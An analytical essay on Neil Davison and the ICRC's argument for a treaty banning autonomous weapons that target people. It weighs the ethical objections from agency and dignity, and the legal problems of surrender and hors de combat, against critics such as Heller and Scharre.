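# Neil Davison's case for banning autonomous weapons designed to target humans

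## Neil Davison, the ICRC and weapons that select their own targets

Neil Davison is a scientific and policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that protects and assists people caught up in war. He specialises in weapons, and since 2017 he has explained the ICRC's position on autonomous weapon systems in print and in interviews. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Armed forces have had some of these weapons for years, chiefly to shoot down incoming missiles, and the ICRC accepts that kind of use within limits. It wants states to adopt a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot predict.

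### Davison's post and his signed work

Davison trained as a biologist and holds a PhD in Peace Studies. Before he joined the ICRC in 2011, he researched arms control at the University of Bradford and advised on international security at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. In 2017 he was Scientific and Policy Adviser in the Arms Unit of the ICRC's Legal Division. By 2020 he was leading the ICRC's contribution to UN debates on autonomous weapons, according to his speaker's biography for AMLD, a machine-learning conference in Lausanne. By February 2022, when he was rapporteur for the workshop behind the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapon systems* (2022), he was Senior Scientific and Policy Adviser in the Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit. The ICRC's website gives him the same senior title.

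Few works carry Davison's name. The first is a chapter on the legal questions in a collection from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2017), which the ICRC posted on its site on 31 January 2018. A post on the ethical questions followed on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 3 April 2018. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), is a much longer study, published in June 2020 as a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). On 3 March 2021 he gave an interview to Byrne (2021) for *Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, a podcast episode from the Australian disarmament group SafeGround. Two other pieces must be later than May 2021, because they include recommendations the ICRC first made that month. They are Davison's explainer for general readers, *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, and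 a podcast interview, *What happens when machines can decide who to kill?*, from RCRC magazine, the magazine of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement.

Much of what the ICRC has published on the subject names no author. On the day Davison's signed ethics post appeared in April 2018, the ICRC also released a full, unsigned report on ethics with almost the same title. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical paper for UN delegates, was published in the organisation's name alone. So was its formal position of May 2021, which the ICRC (2021) also printed in its journal, the *International Review of the Red Cross*. The two most recent statements of the case also carry only the organisation's name. They are the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal analysis first published in October 2025, and the ICRC's *A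 Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a two-page appeal to governments.

Boulanin, Davison and their co-authors stated that the opinions in the 2020 study were their own and did not represent the official views of SIPRI or the ICRC. The 2021 position, however, is the ICRC's, whoever drafted it. Maurer, the organisation's president at the time, presented it to diplomats in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*. Given his job, Davison very probably contributed to the unsigned papers, but there is no record of how much of them he wrote.

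### The ICRC's mandate and how it judges a new weapon

The ICRC describes its mission as purely humanitarian. It takes no side in a war, acts independently of governments, and works to protect the life and dignity of people caught up in armed conflict or other violence. It also tries to prevent suffering by promoting and strengthening international humanitarian law (IHL). IHL limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting.

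A central rule of IHL is distinction, which requires parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Nor may anyone attack a fighter who is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") because he is surrendering, captured, or defenceless through wounds or sickness. Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rules on precautions require attackers, among other things, to call off an attack when it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. In his 2017 chapter, Davison stressed that these duties bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that no one can transfer them to a machine or a computer program.

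Davison told Byrne that the ICRC's work on weapons focuses on two linked matters: the risk to civilians and to fighters who are out of the fight, and whether the weapon is compatible with IHL. There is little evidence from the field about a new weapon, so the ICRC tries to assess its foreseeable impact. Davison called this "quite difficult", because people make many claims about what a weapon can do and how armies will use it, and these claims often don't hold up in practice. He said some of them come from quite unrealistic scenarios.

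This rule is sensible for judging manufacturers' claims, but it also applies to warnings, including predictions of what autonomous weapons would do to people in a crowded city. The ICRC's argument therefore relies heavily on how these weapons function, which is known, and on experience with mines, the one crude type of autonomous weapon that armies have used widely against people.

### How an autonomous weapon works

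A loitering munition is a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target, and an army might use one in autonomous mode against tanks.

An operator launches the munition and switches it on, and its sensors begin to measure its surroundings. The ICRC notes that, depending on the type of weapon, they may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. Software compares these readings with a target profile, a generalized pattern of sensor data that represents a kind of target. The profile of a tank might be its outline or its infrared signature. In the RCRC magazine interview, Davison gave the example of an incoming missile, which is identified by its speed and trajectory. When the readings match the profile, the weapon strikes. A human supervisor may be able to stop it, but after activation nobody has to make a further decision or approve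 the target.

Davison writes in his explainer, "It is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike". The operator knows what type of target the munition is designed to detect, and roughly where and for how long it will search, but not which vehicle it will hit or exactly when and where. Davison identifies two practical difficulties with this. The shape that triggers the strike may be a civilian car. Even if it is a military vehicle, there may be civilians next to it at that moment whom the operator could not have seen when switching on the weapon.

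The effects of older weapons are also uncertain, since a shell can miss or someone can walk into its path. But the gun crew has picked a place and a time, and can consider who is likely to be there. Davison told Byrne that autonomous weapons bring a move from very specific decisions, in which a person chooses a target and attacks it at a chosen time and place, to "a sort of generalized decision-making". The ICRC says autonomous weapons create difficulties for compliance with IHL that other weapons do not create, or create to a lesser degree.

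None of this requires artificial intelligence, since a pressure plate and a fuse are enough. Machine learning adds more uncertainty, because software that has built its own model from training data may be a "black box" whose outputs even experts struggle to predict or explain. Some systems also keep learning while in use, so what counts as a target could change after the operator has switched the weapon on. In the explainer, Davison calls this "unpredictability by design". He distinguishes it from the more basic uncertainty about what will pass in front of the sensors, which would remain even if the software worked perfectly.

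A remote-controlled drone can look identical from the ground to one that selects its own targets, but a person controls its targeting. The ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes armed, remotely piloted aircraft as central to many military operations today. The pilot may be very far away, but a person watches the picture from the drone, picks out a particular vehicle or individual, and decides when to fire. Even if that person makes a terrible mistake, a human has still chosen the target. Much the same aircraft could instead use sensors and software to select targets. This is why Davison told the RCRC magazine of a possible "big shift" in whether such systems stay under remote control or target autonomously. He was referring to systems such as small quadcopters, ground robots, boats and submarines.

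The ICRC's definition excludes missiles that steer themselves to a target a person has already designated, drones that merely navigate by themselves, and software that recommends targets to a human commander, even when it runs on AI. States have never agreed on one definition, and the contributors to the UNODA collection each used their own. In 2017, Davison defined an autonomous weapon as one with autonomy in its "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. He chose this definition for its breadth. It covers weapons that already exist, and he wrote that it was not meant to prejudge which of them are lawful.

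### The weapons already in use

Davison's 2017 list of existing examples consisted of missile and rocket defence weapons, "active protection" systems that shield a vehicle against incoming fire, certain missiles, loitering munitions and torpedoes, and some "sentry" weapons. Sentry weapons guard a perimeter, so they are probably the closest on the list to weapons against people. Nearly everything else on it is meant to destroy objects.

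Armed forces have also strictly limited how they use most of these weapons. According to the ICRC, they typically use them only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, which are military objectives by nature and not because of how someone uses them. A warship that was a lawful target when the operator switched the weapon on will still be one an hour later. Most of the weapons operate only where there are no civilians, or behind barriers that keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene.

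Missile defence shows why these limits matter. In autonomous mode, a defensive system has a narrow task, and the force operating it makes sure that no civilian aircraft are in the area. The operator still cannot tell exactly when the system will fire or at what, but Davison told Byrne that the precautions keep this uncertainty from endangering civilians. He considers such a weapon autonomous and, in those conditions, manageable, so his objection cannot be to autonomy itself.

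Davison calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. A soldier lays a mine and leaves it unsupervised. Its fuse senses the weight or movement of whoever or whatever arrives and sets it off, perhaps long after the soldier has gone. Armies have used mines with far fewer restrictions than missile defences, and the harm to civilians led many states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

It is less clear how long the restraint will last with the newer systems. The ICRC lists several trends that could weaken it, including the rapid adoption of AI in targeting, the development of swarms, and armies' interest in using autonomous weapons against more kinds of targets and in more situations. Davison adds in his explainer that there is interest in using them to target humans directly, though he names no country or product. The ICRC's appeal of June 2026 is more alarmed in tone than its legal paper and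 describes the weapons as "spreading fast", but gives no figures. The legal paper, reissued only three months earlier, still presents use against military objects as the normal practice. Both can be true if armies are buying more autonomous weapons but still using them against the same kinds of target. Neither document shows how far use against people has already gone.

### From a call for limits to a proposed ban

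The ICRC first publicly voiced concern about autonomous weapons in 2011, the year Davison joined. In March 2014 it brought experts together in Geneva and published their discussions in *Autonomous weapon systems*. In 2015 it began to call on states to agree international limits. It held a second expert meeting in March 2016 in Versoix, near Geneva, and published those discussions in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016).

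For several years the ICRC left open where those limits should lie. In his April 2018 post on ethics, Davison suggested that concern for human agency and dignity might "perhaps" rule out autonomous weapons against people altogether. In SIPRI's 2020 announcement of its joint study with the ICRC, he called for "strict constraints". As late as March 2021, he mentioned distinguishing between weapons that target people and those that target objects as one way to set limits, alongside restrictions on time, area and surroundings.

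Two months later the ICRC recommended that states adopt a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people, prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, and restrict all others. The words "or used" would extend the first ban to a weapon that was built to find vehicles but is turned on people. A weapon counts as unpredictable if its user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, a requirement to operate only where no civilians are present, and effective human supervision. Careful armed forces already do much of this with their missile defences, so the ban on weapons against people would constrain states that hope to extend autonomy more than those content with the systems they have.

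States have not yet adopted the proposal in a treaty. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. After the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had again failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

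## 2017–2018: The ethical objection to machines killing people

On 28 and 29 August 2017 the ICRC brought fourteen outside experts to Geneva for a round-table on the ethics of autonomous weapons. They included the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Alexander Leveringhaus, several researchers in robotics and AI, and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, which was already campaigning for a ban. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems & the dictates of public conscience*, the aim was to review the main ethical issues and consider whether ethics supports a requirement for human control.

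Davison's April 2018 post on the ICRC's blog and the ICRC's full report, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), both grew out of this meeting. The report is unsigned, but a footnote credits Davison with preparing it. The report's conclusions are the ICRC's, and the experts at the round-table did not necessarily share them.

In his post Davison complained that ethics had often seemed "something of an afterthought" in diplomatic talks, where states preferred to discuss legal compliance. The Martens Clause, a provision of IHL dating from 1899, connects ethics and law. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether this is a binding test for weapons or only a moral guideline. The ICRC did not try to settle this, but noted that moral revulsion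 had preceded the treaties on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, and might precede a new treaty too.

Some ethical objections to autonomous weapons depend on the technology's current limits. Since technology is hard to predict, the ICRC focused on objections that would still hold if the weapons worked perfectly.

### From moral agency to the particular attack

The argument begins from the premise that people have moral agency, meaning they can weigh reasons and answer for what they do, while machines are inanimate objects. Davison told Byrne in 2021 that machine calculations are not equivalent to human judgment "and they never will be", because only people have legal obligations and moral responsibilities. His claim is meant to hold however capable software becomes. On this view, a weapon that recognised soldiers better than any human could would still be an object that someone uses.

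Davison wrote in 2018 that the intent of the person who activates an autonomous weapon must be closely enough connected to the consequences of the specific attack that results. In his view, it is not enough to say that "humans have developed, deployed and activated the weapon system".

Autonomy loosens that connection because the user chooses a type of target, an area and a period, rather than a specific target at a specific place and time, such as the ICRC's example of an armoured vehicle at a particular street corner now. How much the connection loosens depends on circumstances such as duration, since a ten-minute flight leaves less room for surprises than two days of loitering. In the ICRC's view, a weapon whose software kept learning after its tests would effectively sever the connection. Reliability helps but does not remove the problem, because a weapon might attack combatants very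 consistently without anyone having made a decision about the particular people it kills.

Finally, Davison argued that these concerns are "most acute" when the weapon targets humans directly. He wrote that ethics could have its most far-reaching implications here, "perhaps precluding" the development and use of anti-personnel autonomous weapons. In the same post, he defined meaningful human control as control that preserves human agency and intent, and added that this does not necessarily exclude autonomy.

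He also suggested that the ethical boundary might already lie at targeting humans, since armies had generally used autonomous weapons only against objects. The ICRC had seen reports of sentry guns with an autonomous mode, but as far as it knew, those in service still needed a person to authorise each attack. Because this argument relies on existing practice, it will weaken if the trends that worry the ICRC continue.

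### Agency, responsibility and dignity

The ICRC usually presents its concerns about agency, responsibility and dignity together, but they are separate claims.

The claim about agency is that a person should decide whether to kill. The ICRC compares autonomous weapons to landmines, because soldiers who lay mines have removed themselves from the decision about any particular victim. It is harder to say at what point this happens with more complicated weapons. Some people therefore propose first agreeing on a minimum level of human control, then working out how supervision and limits on time, area and targets could ensure it. That approach leads to regulation, and to a ban only if no set of limits would be enough.

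Moral responsibility concerns what the user can answer for afterwards. The ICRC accepts that a legal system can, to some extent, deal with legal responsibility by holding the commander or operator to account. Its moral objection is that the user can explain soldiers' deaths by saying they matched the target profile, but may be unable to justify killing them in those circumstances. Drawing on Leveringhaus, the ICRC adds that a person in control of a weapon may decide not to fire on a lawful target for wider ethical reasons, while an autonomous weapon attacks whenever the profile matches. In its position paper, the ICRC (2021) called this a loss of "restraint". Neither document estimates how often soldiers hold their fire in this way, and Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that stress and anger in combat do far more harm than compassion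 does good.

Dignity concerns the person who dies. On this view, it matters how someone is killed, including how the decision was made, and not only whether the killing was lawful. The 2018 report quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who said that the targets of such weapons become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". Davison came closer than Heyns to explaining what dignity requires in his interview with Byrne. He said that preserving human agency requires "some effective human deliberation" about the decision. Without it, nobody has made a morally responsible decision or recognised the dignity of the people who may be killed or injured. Two months later, the ICRC used almost the same words in its position paper.

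This account is an improvement because critics can test it. It also makes dignity depend on agency. If a person has deliberated properly about an attack, the attack respects the dignity of those it kills, at least in this sense. The argument is then about how much deliberation is enough and what the person must consider.

### Bombs, barrages and torpedoes

Armies have long killed people without considering them as individuals. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, replies that if the ICRC's passage about the armoured vehicle were right, many weapons and tactics that states have used for decades without ethical objection would be unethical too. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine released a torpedo at any Soviet submarine it detected. Soldiers use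 barrage fire to cover an area rather than hit a specific target, and fire on suspected positions to see whether anyone shoots back. On dignity, Heller adds that people under a B-52 at 25,000 feet are as nameless to the crew as the targets of an autonomous weapon are to its user.

Heller also disputes the idea that a weapon "decides" anything. He argues that it carries out targeting rules people have given it, so a human has decided to kill. Davison can accept most of this, since he too regards machines as inanimate objects. But he complains that no person decides on the particular attack, and Heller grants that the user of an autonomous weapon often cannot know in advance each target it will engage.

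Heller's examples are not equally strong objections to Davison's case. The torpedo and the CAPTOR mine are autonomous weapons on Davison's broad definition, and his 2017 list of existing systems included certain torpedoes. They show that states tolerate autonomy against submarines, but Davison never proposed to ban that outright. Barrage fire and bombing are different because a person decides where and when to strike, even without knowing who is there. The ICRC makes a similar point about cruise missiles, which may fly a long way but are meant to hit a specific target at a specific time.

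This difference is real, but it shrinks as the limits on an autonomous weapon get tighter. Suppose a soldier switches on an autonomous gun for five minutes to cover a single enemy trench. He knows about as much about who will die as a mortar crew shelling the same trench. If dignity requires effective deliberation, it is hard to see why only the gun would violate it.

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion on legal grounds. In a post on the ICRC's blog on 11 April 2018, he pointed out that the Geneva Conventions define an attack as "acts of violence", in the plural. One attack can therefore include many separate engagements, and a human need not approve every target. The human must still judge whether the attack as a whole is lawful, with enough information about the targets, the weapon and the surroundings. The weapon's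 autonomy must also be limited in time, space, targets and means. Davison, too, refers to a "specific attack", so if Scharre's reading is right, an anti-personnel autonomous weapon could pass Davison's test under tight enough limits. The argument from agency would then support restrictions but not a ban.

Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy, had put the problem in more general terms on the ICRC's blog the day before. Many opponents of autonomous weapons borrow from Immanuel Kant the idea that human beings have an unconditional inner worth. Pop supposed that this worth comes from our ability to make our own choices. An autonomous weapon that kills someone against their will destroys that ability, but so does a missile or an ordinary bullet. She found no satisfactory explanation of what makes autonomous weapons worse, and recommended dropping the word "dignity" from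 the debate until people agreed on its meaning. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, again asks why a machine's decision should violate anyone's dignity.

Some supporters of a ban concede part of this. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Sharkey (2018) finds that these weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but concludes that they are "not unique in this respect". She advises opponents to use several kinds of argument and not rely on dignity alone.

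The best reply comes from Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016), published the year before he attended the round-table. It starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's principle that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person and not merely as part of a situation. Sparrow then concedes most of the comparison with ordinary weapons. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away is unlikely to know whom it will kill, and a mine kills whoever triggers it, so not knowing the victim cannot be enough to rule out respect. However, Sparrow notes that many people also feel uneasy about mines and anonymous long-range killing, so the comparison may count against those weapons as well.

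Sparrow's own argument concerns what people express when they send a machine to kill someone. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the disrespect it expresses. What counts as mutilation depends partly on shared social understandings. Sparrow argues that, similarly, most people already feel that sending a robot to kill human beings treats them like vermin. Using an autonomous gun could then differ morally from using a mortar, even if the users knew and intended the same things. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case "(much) weaker than critics of these systems might prefer".

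The polls that the ICRC collected give him some support. In 2017 Ipsos surveyed 11,500 people in 25 countries and found 56% against autonomous weapons and 24% in favour. But opposition was 69% in Russia, 45% in the United States, 36% in China and 31% in India, which is a weak basis for a convention that is supposed to bind everyone. People may also oppose the weapons simply because they expect them to malfunction.

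A study by Ilse Verdiesen, another participant in the round-table, bears more directly on Sparrow's claim. She surveyed members of the American public and staff of the Dutch defence ministry about autonomous weapons and human-operated drones that produced the same consequences. Lack of respect for human dignity was still one of the main objections to the autonomous weapons, and both groups were similarly concerned about it. But the ministry's staff considered the two kinds of weapon equally "fair".

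### Whether it matters to the victim

Heller doubts that the person about to die would know or care whether a human or a machine had selected her. Nobody can tell from a distance which of them fired a shell, and at close range the same vehicle may be under human or autonomous control. A victim who did know might prefer the machine, which feels no racial hatred, may aim better, and cannot watch her beg for her life and refuse to spare her.

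Some evidence on preferences counts against him. In a 2015 Open Roboethics Initiative survey of 1,000 people from 49 countries, which the ICRC cites, 60% said they would rather be attacked by a remote-controlled weapon than an autonomous one. Answering a questionnaire is not much like being under fire. But the objection about dignity does not require the victim to notice anything. The ICRC asks what a way of killing reveals about the underlying attitude to human life, and that attitude is the same whether or not the victim learns of it. Sparrow's example of the corpse supports this point well, since the dead notice nothing.

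Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, accepts this point. In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), written for The Strategy Bridge, he agrees that a peeping Tom violates his victim's privacy even if nobody catches him. His worry is practical. Armed forces will probably prefer weapons they can switch between remote control and autonomy, so after a death only the people who set the switch will know whether a violation took place. Baker thinks this a strangely intangible basis for regulating war, because the existing rules deal almost entirely with physical harm.

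In its 2021 paper, the ICRC notes that a remote-controlled weapon may need only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine to become autonomous, but it still offers no way for an outsider to tell which mode a weapon was in when it killed. This would make a ban harder to enforce, though it doesn't make the wrong any less real.

### If the machines killed fewer civilians

An objection that would hold even against a perfect weapon would still apply if autonomous weapons spared civilians whom human soldiers would have killed. Heller considers this the most fundamental problem with such arguments. He says they cannot be rebutted, because one either accepts or rejects the premise that avoiding dehumanisation matters more than avoiding mistaken deaths. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, warns that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question.

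Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer regard the same feature as a strength. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), they argue that better technology could answer an objection based on the danger to civilians, and that such an objection also suggests that using these weapons against combatants is acceptable as long as civilians remain unharmed. They would give priority to the ethical principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield.

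The ICRC answers the practical side of Heller's objection. In 2018 it wrote that claims of reduced risk to civilians lacked supporting evidence and depended heavily on context. In 2021 it went further and argued that autonomy makes attacks less precise, since the user knows less about what the weapon will strike. If that is right, the choice between dignity and civilian lives may never arise. But this is a claim about how the weapons will perform, and it could turn out to be wrong if the weapons improve. The ICRC doesn't explain in either paper what states should do in that case. Sparrow, who wants a treaty, concedes that fewer civilian deaths would make a "strong consequentialist case" for using the weapons, whatever the other ethical concerns.

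### The soldiers inside the tank

If an autonomous munition recognises a tank and destroys it, the crew die without anyone having deliberated about them, just as they might if a weapon had found them on foot. The ICRC has admitted this from the start, noting in its 2018 report that weapons aimed at objects can kill the people inside buildings, vehicles, ships and aircraft. Both the ICRC and Davison wrote that ethics might limit even these weapons, depending on the risk to human life. In 2020 Boulanin, Davison and their co-authors acknowledged that the same concerns could arise with inhabited military targets.

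The ICRC's 2021 proposal would nevertheless ban autonomous attacks on infantry but only restrict those on crewed tanks and warships. To explain why its ethical concerns are most acute with human targets, the ICRC contrasts people with "unmanned military objects such as missiles". That contrast is easy to draw because nobody is inside a missile, but it leaves out crewed targets such as tanks.

The closest thing to an ethical reply is the ICRC's remark that an anti-personnel autonomous weapon reduces human life to sensor data. A munition that targets tanks uses a profile of a machine, so nobody has to write a description of the kind of person it should kill. One could argue that this is less degrading, and on Sparrow's view it might be, if most people saw it that way. The polls the ICRC cites do not show whether they do. Davison's own test is whether a person deliberated about the deaths, and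 by that test a tank's crew have the same complaint as the infantry walking beside them.

Neither Davison nor the ICRC gives a full ethical answer to this in the 2018 and 2021 texts. The ICRC's clearer reason for treating tanks differently is legal. A tank generally remains a lawful target throughout the attack, while a soldier on foot may surrender or be wounded before the weapon strikes.

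## 2020–2025: The legal case and the call for a prohibition

Davison first made the legal case under his own name in a chapter for UNODA (2017), which did not call for a ban. He asked whether a commander who sent a mobile weapon to search a wide area for a long time without supervision could still distinguish lawful targets, judge proportionality or take precautions if circumstances changed. He concluded that IHL limits how autonomous a weapon may be, and left states to determine those limits.

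The user of an autonomous weapon also has to make the legal judgment about a target earlier, when activating the weapon, whereas a soldier with an ordinary weapon makes it shortly before firing. Davison therefore wanted the weapon to be predictable, meaning that its user knows how it will function and with what effects, and reliable, meaning that it functions that way consistently. If it still killed someone unlawfully, a court might struggle to convict the user, who may have lacked the knowledge or intent that a war crime requires. Davison thought commanders could still be criminally responsible if they recklessly activated a weapon whose effects they could not reasonably predict.

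### Three kinds of control

In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues tried to define practical limits on autonomous weapons. At a workshop in Stockholm in 2019, experts had worked through fictional but realistic uses of these weapons on land, at sea and in the air. No single set of limits suited every use, but the useful limits fell into three groups.

Controls on the weapon limit what it may target, how long and how far it may search, and what happens if it fails. Controls on the environment keep civilians away, for example with fences, warnings or an exclusion zone at sea. Controls through human–machine interaction let a person watch the weapon and stop it. According to the study, most situations would probably need all three.

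For weapons that target people, Boulanin, Davison and their co-authors doubted that the first two measures would be enough. A fence can keep civilians out of a battlefield, but an enemy soldier inside it can still surrender. They thought such weapons would probably need closer human control in all circumstances, perhaps so close that a person controls every strike and the weapon is no longer autonomous. Their position is close to a ban, but it could still allow a weapon that selects human targets while an operator holds a veto.

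That kind of supervision takes a lot of people. The study cites a rule from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the safe operation of unmanned vehicles:

humans needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people: one for each drone, one for each payload, and a safety officer. Yet according to the ICRC, proponents value autonomous weapons because an army can field more of them with fewer people, strike faster, and continue an attack after the enemy has jammed the radio link. Supervision close enough to protect a surrendering soldier would remove much of this advantage, so few armies may want the supervised weapon that the 2020 study does not rule out.

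### The recommendation of May 2021

In his March 2021 interview with Byrne, Davison said that most states wanted new binding rules, while others preferred non-binding standards. The ICRC had not yet taken a position on that question. On 12 May it supported binding rules, including a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

The ICRC relied on its earlier work, including the 2020 study, rather than on a new incident or test. It added that it was difficult to envisage realistic combat situations in which using these weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of IHL violations. The ICRC considers weapons with unpredictable effects already unlawful because their users cannot direct them at a specific military objective, but it doesn't say the same of every anti-personnel autonomous weapon. Because its claim about combat use is about risk, the ICRC also needs the ethical argument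 about agency and dignity, or a reason for making the law stricter, to justify banning the whole class.

### What the commander must know at activation

IHL requires people to make these judgements about a specific attack, so it matters what counts as one attack. Scharre would allow a single attack to include many engagements. In its 2025 legal paper, the ICRC acknowledged that opinions differ but took a stricter view. It counts each time the weapon selects and engages a person or object as a separate attack, and holds that all of these attacks begin when the weapon is activated. The user must therefore be satisfied at activation that every possible strike will be lawful, no matter who triggers it or where in the area and when it happens.

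For a soldier who wants to surrender, the disagreement matters less than it might seem, because he is protected as an individual once he is hors de combat, even if the operation against his unit is one lawful attack.

In a hypothetical case, a commander activates a loitering munition over a strip of woodland two kilometres long and 500 metres wide. It will search for 40 minutes for targets that combine the heat of a human body with the outline of a rifle. A reconnaissance flight has just found eight enemy soldiers in the wood, all of them fighting, and no civilians. Eleven minutes after activation, one of the soldiers surrenders, laying his rifle on the ground in front of him and raising his hands. A minute later the munition passes overhead, detects a warm body and a rifle, and strikes him.

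The commander was right about all eight soldiers at 14:00, but by 14:12 one of them had surrendered. A narrower target profile would help only partly. If it required a rifle in the hands, the munition would not attack this man, but it might kill an unconscious comrade still gripping his rifle. It would also not attack a soldier who had put his rifle down to throw a grenade. A five-minute search would have ended before this man surrendered, but another soldier might surrender after three minutes.

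Some opponents of a complete ban point out that some battlefields, like this wood, have no civilians. Keeping civilians away removes much of the danger from a missile defence, because an incoming missile cannot surrender. But it does not protect enemy soldiers who gain legal protection during an attack, for example by surrendering.

The same reasoning somewhat weakens the case for the ICRC's more lenient treatment of tanks, since a tank's crew can also surrender, and a munition that identifies a tank by its outline may not detect a white flag on the turret. A tank's status is more stable than a soldier's, but only by degree.

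### Surrender, wounds and civilians who fight

In its 2025 paper, the ICRC explains in more detail why it thinks no profile can cover these cases. There is no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, whereas Canada and the United States take it to mean only that someone wants to negotiate. A soldier putting his weapon down and one about to shoulder it may produce similar sensor readings. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy line to get medical help, which could look like an advance.

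It is even harder to judge whether a civilian may be attacked, because civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and this can depend on their reasons for acting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base, which would look the same on camera whatever his motive. He remains protected if he wants to sell them for himself, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is doing it to help the enemy.

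A sentry watching the theft can't see the man's motive either, so he has to infer it from other things he knows, such as who the man is or what happened at the base last week. If he is still in doubt, he must assess the situation further before attacking. The ICRC admits that these judgements are already complex for people, but argues that a person can use whatever information turns out to be relevant, while the designer of a target profile has to decide in advance what will be relevant.

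### A shell cannot accept a surrender either

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, protects people whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. This gives defenders of autonomous weapons a good argument. If a gun crew ten kilometres away had shelled the wood at 14:12, they could not have seen the soldier lay down his rifle, and few lawyers would accuse them of a crime for killing him. Defenders can argue that the same reasoning applies to the commander who activated the munition, who could not see the soldier either.

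In general, the ICRC holds that users of autonomous weapons must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. Over 40 minutes, one of eight soldiers under attack will quite foreseeably be wounded or surrender. But the same is true of a 40-minute barrage, and armies have long regarded such barrages as lawful. The ICRC also argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. However, that argument concerns precautions to spare civilians, so it does not directly apply to the wounded or surrendering soldier.

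How much the soldiers in the wood lose depends on what the new munition replaces. They lose little if it replaces a barrage, because shells would not have let them surrender either. If it replaces a platoon that would have cleared the wood on foot, they lose the only people who could have taken them prisoner. An army that replaced platoons this way everywhere would still comply with Article 41 on the narrow reading, but its enemies would have far fewer chances to survive by surrendering.

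The rule against denial of quarter comes closest to covering this. It forbids armies to conduct hostilities on the basis that there shall be no survivors. According to the ICRC, an army may break this rule if it uses autonomous weapons that cannot recognise and spare an enemy who is defenceless or clearly surrendering. The ICRC is most concerned about swarms and other large-scale use, where a commander could expect many strikes on soldiers who were already hors de combat.

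The ICRC is right to say "may", because the argument from denial of quarter works better against mass use than against every anti-personnel autonomous weapon. A commander who sends one munition and would gladly take prisoners has not obviously decided that nobody shall survive, whereas one who keeps a swarm over a position until nothing there matches the target profile has come much closer to deciding that.

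### Whether machines would comply better than soldiers

Proponents often say that autonomous weapons will comply with IHL better than people do. The ICRC replied in 2021 that the proper comparison is between people who choose the specific targets of their weapons and people who do not. It argued that the second group will find it harder to foresee and limit the effects of their attacks.

This corrects how proponents frame the question, but it does not settle which group would kill more people unlawfully. A frightened conscript may shoot a man who has his hands up. Software might recognise raised hands more reliably, especially at night, so a commander who relied on it could be responsible for fewer unlawful killings. Boulanin and colleagues reported that some experts at their workshop expected technology to overcome the legal difficulties eventually, while others thought IHL would require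 human judgement however good the technology became.

The ICRC's 2025 paper states without qualification that an autonomous weapon cannot reliably interpret context or ambiguous gestures, citing a 2015 article by Sparrow. Image-recognition software has improved greatly since then, so this part of the case has become less convincing.

The ICRC also regards weapons that use machine learning as likely to have unpredictable effects, and software that could interpret a wounded man's gestures would almost certainly depend on machine learning. A weapon good enough to avoid one of the ICRC's proposed prohibitions might therefore fall under the other. A state that cares mainly about results could answer that it prefers an opaque system that makes few errors to a transparent one that makes many. Nobody has published the battlefield data that would show whether an opaque system with so few errors exists.

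### Whether existing law is enough

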